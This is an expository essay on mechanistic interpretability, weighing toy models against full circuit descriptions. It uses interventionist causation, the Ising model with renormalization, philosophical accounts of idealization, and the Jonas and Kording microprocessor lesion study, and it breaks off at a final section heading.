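# Toy models or full circuit descriptions: which gives causal understanding of neural networks?

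## Two ways to explain a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numerical settings, billions of them in a large language model. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. An automatic procedure called training finds the settings. No engineer writes down the rules by which the finished network works, so researchers have to discover them afterwards. The branch of research that looks for these rules inside the network is called mechanistic interpretability.

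Some researchers explain a trained network by building a toy model, which is a deliberately simplified network, dataset or both that isolates one effect and is simple enough to analyse closely. Others start with the target network, the larger or more realistic network they want to explain, and trace the parts that produce one of its behaviours. Researchers disagree about which approach gives causal understanding, partly because they are asking different questions. Causal understanding here means knowing what would change if something in the network or its training changed.

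### Weights, layers and training

The adjustable settings are the network's weights. In the simplest design, the network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

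Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four ingredients: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a dataset; a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the data; and a learning rule. The basic learning rule is gradient descent. It starts from random weights and repeats one step many times:

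θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" at one position and compares it with a "key" at each of the others, and the strength of each match sets how much of that position's "value" the head copies across. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately: they expand its list of numbers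 into a longer one, apply a nonlinear function, and shrink the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The term h_0 is the initial representation of the tokens, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. This sum makes a transformer easier to take apart than many other designs, because an experimenter can delete or replace a single term. But the terms still depend on one another. Each component's input includes the outputs of earlier components, so a deletion in layer 3 can alter everything from layer 4 onwards.

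### Why a list of weights is not an explanation

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying any information-processing machine: the goal of its computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplication on computer chips, but far less about the algorithm.

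Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding something means having a shorter description from which one could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Being short is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no easier to understand. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, also think an explanation must distill, because a complete causal account of a complicated system would overwhelm the person it was meant to help.

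The distilled accounts use two main units. One is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use the word both for the property and for the thing inside the network that represents it. The two need separate names because they often don't match one to one. One neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers often look for features as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Even then, a property may be represented by more than one structure. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may represent refusal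 too.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A full circuit description identifies the parts involved, explains what each does and how they connect, and aims to leave out nothing relevant. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers would reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output, and that this would exclude most of the field's early work.

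### What it means to know a cause

The account of causal understanding that fits this research best comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate the idea with a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertilizer X₂:

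Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U covers unknown sources of error. The formula is no law of nature, and it will fail for many plants. It explains this plant's height, if only shallowly, provided it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with more water.

The "what if" in such questions refers to an intervention, a change to one part of a system that leaves the others alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out Woodward's conditions for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention must completely replace X's usual causes, must not affect Y except through X, must not be caused by anything that affects Y by another route, and must leave Y's other causes unchanged. These conditions help distinguish what causes Y from what only predicts it. For example, a barometer's reading predicts storms because air pressure drives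 both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm.

The same entry contains an example that bears directly on neural networks. It compares two theories of three quantities, X, Y and Z. In the first, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, so X influences Z partly through Y. The second keeps the equation for Y but has Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V, so Y has no influence on Z. The two theories fit every observation of X, Y and Z equally well. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, then d = 7, and raising X by one raises Z by seven on either theory. But if an experimenter intervenes to raise Y by one, Z rises by three on the first theory and doesn't change on the second.

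An explanation of a network can reproduce the network's outputs on every input anyone tries and still describe the wrong intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and agreement on the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. Here, "faithfulness" alone means how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test it by intervening on the network.

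They have two standard ways of doing so. Consider the small network in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), where an input X produces activations H₁, which produce activations H₂, which produce the output Y. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting one neuron in H₂ to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs. Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, takes two runs. The experimenter runs the network on one input and stores the activations, then runs it on a different input, overwrites some of the activations with the stored ones, and observes what happens to the output. Suppose the two prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy. If patching one component from the French run into the Italian run turns "Rome" into "Paris", that component carries information that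 decides between the answers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the component's natural value, and "do" marks the value z₂ that the experimenter forces on the component.

Woodward's conditions are hard to meet in medicine or economics, but they are easy to meet in a network because the experimenter can set one number and compute the effects from known equations. Choosing that number is still difficult. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the plant formula would break down if the water came from a high-pressure hose that damaged the plant. Setting an activation to zero can cause a similar problem. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, zero is typically outside the range of values that the rest of the network received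 during training, so any damage to the output may be due as much to the unusual value as to the loss of the component. Substituting activations from other real inputs reduces the problem, but the result then depends on which inputs the experimenter picks.

### Three questions that run together

"How does this network work?" can be at least three different questions, and an intervention that lets us answer one may be useless for answering the others.

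To find out what a trained network computes on particular inputs, researchers can change activations inside it, as they mostly do in circuit research. Ablation cannot show why training produced that computation instead of another, because it leaves the training history unchanged. To answer that question, researchers need to change the data, the learning rate or the architecture and train again. Simon and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability researchers have generally put describing learned mechanisms ahead of explaining how and why they form, although they have produced some well-known studies of formation. In their own programme, Simon and colleagues start from the training process and mostly try to predict coarse statistics of it.

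Simon and colleagues use the word "universality" for behaviour that many networks share, and they collect evidence of it. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The evidence that networks share internal representations is weaker, because how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used.

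Confusing these questions makes each side's results look weaker or stronger than they are. A mathematical theory of why a small network acquires a mechanism does not prove that a large language model contains it. Tracing a circuit in one language model, however carefully, does not show whether the same model would develop that circuit if trained from a different random start.

### What counts as a toy model

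The term "toy model" comes from physics, where the data are facts about nature and scientists choose only the model. Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), points out that AI researchers can simplify the network and the data independently, which gives four combinations.

When both the network and the data are simple, researchers can hope for exact mathematics. Liu's example is a study of how attention comes to concentrate on a few tokens during training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's "physics" of language models combines a complex network with simple data by giving realistic language models carefully controlled artificial tasks. A simple network can also be used to study complex data. If a network with a built-in symmetry fits real measurements well, the measurements probably have that symmetry. Ordinary modern AI, such as an image generator trained on photographs, combines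 a complex network with complex data. Liu counts every combination except this last one as a toy model. This definition is broad, since it includes full-sized language models whenever their task is artificial, but using it requires asking whether the network or the data has been simplified.

A model can simplify a network by abstraction or by idealization. Abstraction leaves out details without saying anything false, as when a circuit diagram shows attention heads but not individual neurons. Idealization deliberately adds an assumption known to be false, as when a theorist gives a network infinitely many neurons per layer. Philosophers of science have defended idealization at length. Abstraction and idealization often occur together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* treats idealized, toy and minimal models as overlapping categories.

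A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does produce it in the target network. A toy model by itself gives only a how-possibly explanation. To get a how-actually explanation, someone has to show transfer, which means that the mechanism or law from the toy model also holds in the target network.

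Liu reports a common complaint that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. Engineers have the same problem with scale models. The *Causation and Manipulability* entry notes that a small replica can mimic a natural process and still miss its causes, because some process too weak to matter in the replica becomes important at full size. Liu suggests building a series of intermediate cases between the toy and the real network, changing one thing at a time. One of his students had seen an odd phenomenon in an image generator and reproduced it in a tiny network with two-dimensional data, but nobody could tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data down to ten pictures. Intermediate cases like this can show where the behaviour changes. Even if the behaviour persists in all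 of them, the mechanism may not, and someone would have to intervene in several of them to find out.

### Three tests

Toy models and circuit descriptions are so different that we need common standards to compare them. Three are enough for the cases that follow.

The most important test of an explanation is whether it predicts the results of interventions on the target network. For a circuit, this means that ablating its parts should destroy the behaviour and disabling everything else should preserve it. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely pass both checks while staying small, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. The same test can be applied to a toy model, which may do better when the intervention changes the training data.

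The next consideration is range, meaning the inputs and networks for which an account holds. Hitchcock and Woodward measure explanatory depth by range. Galileo's law of falling bodies gives the right times for stones dropped from towers on Earth but fails on Mars, while Newton's theory covers both because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward insist, however, that depth comes from covering other possible states of the same system, not from covering many other systems. If they are right, a toy model gains depth by identifying a variable, such as the number of layers or the frequency of a pattern in the data, whose change would alter the result in any one network. Finding the same result in a hundred networks would not by itself add depth. A circuit description may instead hold only for a handful of chosen prompts, and Barez and colleagues list such cherry-picking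 among the field's standing problems.

Finally, a person must be able to reason with the account. Without this requirement, the best explanation of any network would be a copy of the network. Someone could predict the effect of any intervention on any input by running the experiment on the copy, but that wouldn't help them predict the next result without running another experiment. This requirement is also the easiest of the three to satisfy dishonestly. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. They propose checking whether people can use an explanation, for instance to debug a model, which is harder to fake than a feeling of having understood.

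## The Ising model of a magnet

The Ising model is the best-known toy model in physics. Ernst Ising studied it in the 1920s as a model of a magnet. It leaves out almost everything that distinguishes one magnet from another, but physicists still use it to predict measurements on real magnets, and even on fluids such as carbon dioxide. They can also show mathematically why many of its omissions don't affect those predictions. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the simplifications, and their answers imply different standards for a toy model of a neural network.

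### Spins on a grid

The model places a "spin" at every point of a regular grid. A spin stands for the magnetism of one atom and has only two possible values, +1 (up) and −1 (down). Each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours, and the energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J Σ S_i S_j

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs. With a positive J, a pair that points the same way lowers the energy by J, and a pair that points opposite ways raises it by J. Heat works against this preference. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so everything depends on one number, K = J/kT. A large K means strong coupling or a low temperature. For two spins on their own, the odds of agreement are e^(2K) to 1, which is about 7.4 to 1 when K = 1 and only 1.2 to 1 when K = 0.1.

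In many real magnets, the spins can point in any direction, the atoms vibrate, and forces reach beyond the nearest neighbours. The Ising model ignores the vibrations, which is an abstraction, and sets the longer-range forces to exactly zero, which is an idealization.

On a two-dimensional square grid, the average spin is zero at high temperatures because the ups and downs cancel. When the grid cools below a critical temperature, more spins point one way than the other, and the grid becomes magnetic without any outside field. Physicists call this change a phase transition. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the transition at K ≈ 0.44. Only an infinite grid has a sharp transition, while a large finite one has a steep but smooth change.

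Ising solved only the one-dimensional chain, a simplification that removed the transition he was looking for. He showed that the chain has no transition above absolute zero, then wrongly argued that the three-dimensional model has none either.

### Why fluids behave like magnets

In a sealed container of water, liquid and vapour can exist side by side up to a critical temperature of 647 K, above which there is no longer any difference between them. For carbon dioxide the critical temperature is 304 K. The philosopher Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes what happens just below it. The difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks according to a power law:

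ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour ∝ ε^β

Here ε is the fractional distance below the critical temperature, and β is a critical exponent. If β is 0.33, moving ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the density difference about 2.1 times smaller. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids in rescaled units and found that they fell on the same curve. The magnetization of a magnet vanishes in the same way, with nearly the same β.

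Batterman, using figures from a 1971 survey, gives β as 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model. For the two-dimensional model β is 1/8. An older theory, which replaces each spin's neighbours with their average, gives 1/2 in every case. The match between 0.35 and 0.315 is loose, but later work has found closer agreement. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reviews another exponent, ν, which describes how quickly the correlated regions grow as a system approaches its critical point. Measurements on fluids, fluid mixtures and magnets with a single preferred axis give 0.63, with an uncertainty of about 0.01, and calculations for the three-dimensional Ising model give 0.630. The measurements are about twenty years old and, according to the review, not especially accurate.

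Physicists call this sharing of exponents universality, and they group systems with the same exponents into universality classes. According to a hypothesis Batterman takes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff, a system's class depends only on its dimension and the symmetry of its ordered state. In the Ising model, the symmetry is that up and down are interchangeable.

Kadanoff used a physical picture to explain why so little else matters. Near the critical temperature, a fluid contains droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour, at every size from a few molecules to very large regions. The forces between molecules still reach only a short distance, but the droplets link the behaviour of molecules that are far apart, and most details of the forces have little effect on fluctuations at that scale. To turn the picture into a calculation, physicists needed a way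 to work out how a system's description changes at larger and larger scales.

### Summing out every second spin

The renormalization group is a method for repeatedly rewriting a model in terms of fewer, more widely spaced spins and tracking how the couplings change. Kenneth Wilson developed it in the early 1970s, building on Kadanoff's idea of replacing each block of spins with a single one. Most such calculations need approximations, but the calculation is exact for the one-dimensional chain. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) explains it for beginners.

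Take three neighbouring spins S₁, S₂ and S₃, and hold the outer two fixed. S₂ can point up or down, and the weights of these two cases add up to

e^(K(S₁+S₃)) + e^(−K(S₁+S₃))

If the outer spins agree, the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, it is 2. Now suppose that S₂ is gone and that S₁ and S₃ interact directly with some coupling K′. Their weights would be A·e^(K′) when they agree and A·e^(−K′) when they disagree, where the constant A has no effect on which arrangements are more likely. Matching the two descriptions and dividing one equation by the other gives

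e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Doing this for every second spin turns the chain into another Ising chain with half as many spins, twice the spacing and a new coupling. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes that no new kind of interaction appears.

For K = 1, the hyperbolic tangent is 0.762, its square is 0.580, and the coupling whose hyperbolic tangent is 0.580 is K′ ≈ 0.66. Repeating the step gives couplings of 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. The hyperbolic tangent of any finite K is below one, so repeated squaring drives it to zero, and spins far enough apart behave as if they were independent. The chain therefore can't settle on one overall direction, so it has no phase transition above absolute zero.

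A very cold chain takes more steps to reach weak coupling. At large K, each step subtracts about 0.35 from the coupling. A chain that starts at K = 10 needs about 26 steps to fall below K = 1, and by then the remaining spins are some 67 million sites apart. Such a chain has very long aligned stretches but still no overall direction. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a course text on quantum mechanics, warns against thinking of the drop in coupling as heating. The surroundings keep the chain at the same temperature throughout, while the effective coupling between the remaining spins weakens.

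### How details become irrelevant

The same procedure is harder in two dimensions. Colour the square grid like a checkerboard and sum out the spins on the white squares. Each white spin had four neighbours, and removing it leaves those four interacting in new ways, including across diagonals and as a group of four. Repeating the step would produce more and more kinds of coupling. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) keeps only two of them, K between nearest neighbours and L between diagonal ones, and simplifies the equations to

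K′ = 2K² + L
L′ = K²

Apart from the trivial solution with no coupling, these equations have one fixed point, a pair of values that they leave unchanged. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) gives it as K = 1/3 and L = 1/9.

Two magnets differ in their microscopic forces. The first has K = 0.392 and no diagonal coupling, while the second has K = 0.300 and a diagonal coupling of L = 0.165. After four steps, the first has K = 0.334 and L = 0.108, and the second has K = 0.331 and L = 0.112. Their couplings are now almost the same, and both magnets are close to the fixed point.

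Any small departure from the fixed point has two parts. One part changes sign at each step and shrinks to about 0.39 of its previous size. Physicists call such details irrelevant because they die away on large scales. The other part grows by a factor of 1.72 at each step and measures how far the magnet is from its critical temperature. With no diagonal coupling, a magnet that starts at K = 0.38 drifts towards disorder, and one that starts at K = 0.40 drifts towards order. The growth factor determines the exponent ν. Because this factor is a property of the fixed point, both magnets have the same ν even though their forces differ.

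These two equations are a crude approximation. They give a critical coupling of 0.392 for the ordinary square grid, where the exact value is 0.441, and a ν of 0.64, where the exact value in two dimensions is 1. Calculations that keep more couplings are more accurate. But even the crude version shows how a detail can matter at the scale of atoms without affecting the exponents.

It also shows that some details cannot be left out. In one dimension the equation is different and has no fixed point at a finite, non-zero coupling, which is why Ising drew the wrong conclusion from his chain. Symmetry matters too. Batterman notes that if the spins can point in any direction, the magnet belongs to another universality class. In terms of Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions, physicists can use the calculation to work out which interventions would change the exponents. Thinning a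 magnet until it behaves as a two-dimensional film would change them, but replacing carbon dioxide with xenon would not.

### Do shared features explain, or the proof that nothing else matters?

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, the philosophers Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a minimal model, which keeps only the bare essentials of a real system, explains the system's behaviour because someone has shown that the omitted details are irrelevant. They think the common view, that a simple model explains a system because it shares the system's important features, leaves out the part that explains. They want an explanation to answer three questions: why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details make no difference, and why such different systems share those features.

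Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of flowing liquid. Particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules, and when physicists average over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as in a real liquid. Particles in real liquids don't move on a grid. They argue that physicists are justified in using the model because they can show by renormalization that it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids.

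Batterman supports this view with a remark by the physicist Michael Fisher. Fisher thought that even if a computer could solve the full quantum equations for a fluid and produce the right exponent, physicists would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. The remark is relevant to full circuit descriptions because a complete calculation for carbon dioxide would not predict what xenon does. Repeating the calculation for xenon and then for nickel would produce more matching exponents without explaining why they match.

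Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. If a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should explain the model equally well, yet no scientist uses water to explain the Ising model. He also argued that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a feature the model and the fluid share, so the account becomes a version of the view it was meant to replace. Finally, he saw no reason why an explanation must answer all three of Batterman and Rice's questions. If a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, it does so even when nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

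McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replied that Lange had mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many different systems, and the renormalization argument explains that pattern, rather than the model or any single fluid. McKenna accepts that systems in a class share features but denies that listing them explains anything. Without the argument, the similarity between the grid of hopping particles and a real liquid might be a mathematical coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it.

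McKenna's reply works well for universality, but he concedes that a minimal model explains nothing by itself. That is a large concession, because many people who build toy models do want to explain one particular system. In his 2017 paper, Batterman agrees with Lange that Fisher talked about shared features, and says the open question is why those features are the important ones. The remaining dispute is whether the proof of irrelevance is part of the explanation or only evidence for it. On either view, a physicist needs the proof, or some substitute for it, before relying on the model for a new fluid.

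Systems in the same universality class can have very different causes and mechanisms, as Rice stresses in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, and this limit matters a great deal for neural networks. Attraction between molecules drives a fluid's transition, while the alignment of spins drives a magnet's, so we can't infer either mechanism from the exponent they share.

### Strevens and Potochnik on useful falsehoods

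Michael Strevens gives a simpler account that doesn't depend on universality. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, he argues that the purpose of an idealization, besides simplifying the calculations, is to flag a factor that makes no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. On this account, when chemists make the false assumption that gas molecules have no size, they correctly signal that collisions between molecules play no part in explaining Boyle's law, the inverse relation between a gas's pressure and its volume.

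Whether a factor makes a difference depends on what we want to explain. Strevens can accept setting the diagonal coupling to zero in an Ising model explanation of the exponents, because this doesn't change them, but it does change the critical temperature. In the approximate equations above, adding a diagonal coupling of 0.165 lowers the critical value of K from 0.392 to 0.300. So on Strevens's view, a model without that coupling can't fully explain why a magnet that has it loses its magnetism at a particular temperature.

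Angela Potochnik is more permissive. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she argues that scientists may idealize away even factors that make a difference, if doing so exposes a causal pattern they care about. Following Woodward, she defines a causal pattern as a regularity in how changing one thing would change another, possibly with exceptions and over a limited range. Her example is biologists' assumption of an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. The assumption is useless in an account of drift, but acceptable in an account of what natural selection did, even if drift also affected the outcome, as long as drift didn't overwhelm selection.

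Potochnik adds in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists keep using the ideal gas law even when they have more accurate equations, because the extra detail would hide the pattern. Strevens could answer that the simpler law is merely convenient. Potochnik's view fits scientific practice better, but it makes bad models easier to defend, since a modeller can always say that the model was not meant to capture whatever it gets wrong. She guards against this by requiring that the real system fit the pattern.

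Philosophers disagree about the assumption of infinite size. Strevens points out that biologists' models contain no number that can be set to zero to remove drift, so biologists let the population grow towards infinity instead. If a variant's expected share of the next generation is 60 per cent, its actual share can easily stray from that in a population of 10, but rarely strays far in a population of 1,000. Strevens treats this limit as a genuine idealization. The philosopher John Norton thinks such limits only approximate large finite systems and do not describe an infinite one. Batterman says physicists need infinite systems to find the fixed point, though he agrees that the result applies to large finite systems near their critical temperature.

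For anyone who wants to check an idealization, the more useful point comes from Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. They argue that scientists don't need a complete description of the real system, which they never have anyway. A somewhat more realistic model is enough. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores both the size of the molecules and the forces between them, and the van der Waals equation puts them back:

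(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

In the van der Waals equation, the constant a represents the attraction between molecules and b represents their volume. As both go to zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law, which shows that the law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is also idealized, but it shows where the simpler law fails.

When no such parameter is available, Luo and Chua allow other checks. Physicists once suspected that the singularities in their models of black holes came from assuming perfect symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities by a different mathematical route, without assuming the symmetry. A model can also gain support from measurement, as Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom did when its predictions came close to the measured value of the Rydberg constant. This check is weaker, because a model can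 give the right number and still be wrong about the mechanism, as Bohr's was in assuming that electrons move in definite orbits.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

The Ising model also benefits from its connection to established physics. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it is not. They class the Ising model as embedded. Their simplest embedded case is a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet. This model is false because it leaves out the other planets, but astronomers can use Newton's laws to add them and correct the orbit. They therefore know both that the model is approximately true and how to improve it.

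An embedded toy model can give how-actually understanding if two conditions hold. First, the general theory must provide a way to interpret and justify the model's idealizations, and the explanation must be at least approximately true under that interpretation. Second, the scientist must be able to grasp the model.

Their main autonomous example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups of agents start in random positions on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours belong to its own group. After a few rounds, the groups have separated into blocks. The model shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist preferences, but not that segregation in Chicago arose this way, because it leaves out income and education, and there is no general theory of cities for working out how those factors would combine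 with the 30 per cent rule. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that Schelling's model gives only how-possibly understanding. They don't claim that this holds for every autonomous model.

Adding realism doesn't necessarily help. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, family circumstances and work histories he based on real data. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp a model this complex, and by their definition, nobody can understand unemployment through a model they can't grasp. A full circuit description of a large network could have the same problem.

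### What a toy model of a network would need

Toy networks resemble embedded models in that a small network obeys the same equations as a large one, and researchers know those equations exactly. But astronomers can use Newton's laws to correct the one-planet orbit for Jupiter, whereas researchers have no comparable way to use a network's equations to correct a small network's mechanism for fifty more layers and a training set of real text. They have to train the large network and look. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that could provide more of these corrections. Until one exists for the behaviour in question, a toy network is in much the same position as Schelling's model, and researchers have to show by experiment that its mechanism transfers.

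Batterman and Rice's justification would be the hardest to establish. Researchers would need a transformation that removes detail step by step from both the toy and the target, and they would have to show that the differences between the two disappear as it is applied. Similar-looking graphs would not be enough. Physicists have tried to apply renormalization to neural networks, with disputed results. Even a success would only cover large-scale behaviour, such as how fast errors fall as networks grow. It would not show that the toy and the target contain the same circuit, because systems in the same universality class can have different mechanisms.

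To meet Lange's lower standard, researchers would have to identify the feature that the toy model and the target share and show that it produces the behaviour in both. For instance, if a behaviour in the toy model depends on how often some pattern occurs in the training data, researchers could retrain the target on data where the pattern is rarer and check whether the behaviour weakens as predicted.

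To use Strevens's defence, a researcher would have to show that each simplification makes no difference to the result, most directly by putting the missing detail back. Testing the details one at a time may not be enough. Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, observes that accounts like Strevens's typically justify distortions one by one, and Luo and Chua accept that in some models the assumptions are too interconnected for this. If a toy network uses artificial data and has no attention heads, its result might hold when either real data or attention heads are added, but fail when both are. For a toy model that assumes infinitely wide layers, Luo and Chua's first method is a cleaner test. Researchers train networks of increasing width and check whether they converge on the model's prediction.

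Potochnik asks for less than Strevens, but her defence still requires a clear statement of what the model is for. A toy network might correctly show why raising the learning rate makes training unstable, but be no use for finding the highest safe rate for a particular language model. Similarly, the Ising model gives the exponent of a real fluid but not its boiling point. The researcher would still have to show that the pattern holds in the target over a stated range of learning rates, and that nothing else there overwhelms it.

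A toy network that meets none of these standards can still do what Schelling's model does. If a one-layer network learns a task, the task doesn't require two layers, however larger networks perform it.

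## A microprocessor with every transistor known

Physicists can predict how a fluid behaves near its critical point while ignoring most of what it is made of. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose every detail was available. They recorded everything that happened inside a computer chip that engineers understand completely, then checked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover what the engineers know.

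### Three games as behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An early Atari game console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. The images showed 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The reconstruction includes another 1,018 that were not visible but were inferred from the wiring. A simulator based on this diagram tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

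Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each game's startup.

Several methods gave results that would look like discoveries if they came from a brain. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond most to particular stimuli, but the transistors shown in the study have no direct role in setting that brightness. Averaging the switching over a region of the chip produced rhythms with a frequency spectrum like the brain's. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly showed that the registers (small stores for the numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results collect. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's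 influence on the registers.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The experiment closest to circuit research was a set of lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference to any game, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) A neuroscientist might say that some of the last group are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors.

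Each intervention sets a single transistor directly and lets the rest of the chip respond, as Woodward's conditions require. This shows that Donkey Kong would not have started with that transistor stuck on, but not that the transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits. Suppose one of them handles the carry in an addition, and only Donkey Kong uses a carry before its first frame. Forcing that transistor on would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor does the same job in every program.

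If a fourth game needed the same carry, the transistor would no longer look specialized. Jonas and Kording had a fourth game, Asteroids, but left it out because it did not reliably produce pictures. The 1,565 transistors with no effect are hard to interpret too. Some may do nothing during start-up, and others may already be on at the important moments, so forcing them on changes nothing.

### Data, description and understanding

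Engineering students learn a different account of the same chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as the unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Someone who knows this can predict what would happen if the program changed or a particular adder broke, usually without thinking about individual transistors.

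Jonas and Kording had complete data, since the simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of recordings per second. They also had a complete description, because the wiring diagram was sufficient to run the games. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (Baetu, 2015) proposes simulation as a test of whether an account of a mechanism is complete, and the wiring diagram passes. Neither the data nor the diagram gave them the understanding that the chip's engineers had. Having a neural network's weights likewise provides complete data and a complete description, but not an engineer's understanding of how the network works.

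The engineers' account of the chip is itself a circuit description, organized into levels, so the chip does not show that detailed explanations fail. Jonas and Kording list what would have helped them find this description: controlling which code the processor ran, so that it repeated a single operation; knowing in advance that processors contain adders; and using methods that look for levels or compare several processors. Circuit researchers can already do the first to some extent, because they choose the prompts and can use activation patching to replace one piece of information with another instead of only breaking a part. The chip experiment is therefore strong evidence against explaining a network with a list of the components it needs, and weaker evidence against circuit research that isolates one computation and tests what each part contributes.

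### Can anyone shorten a trained network?

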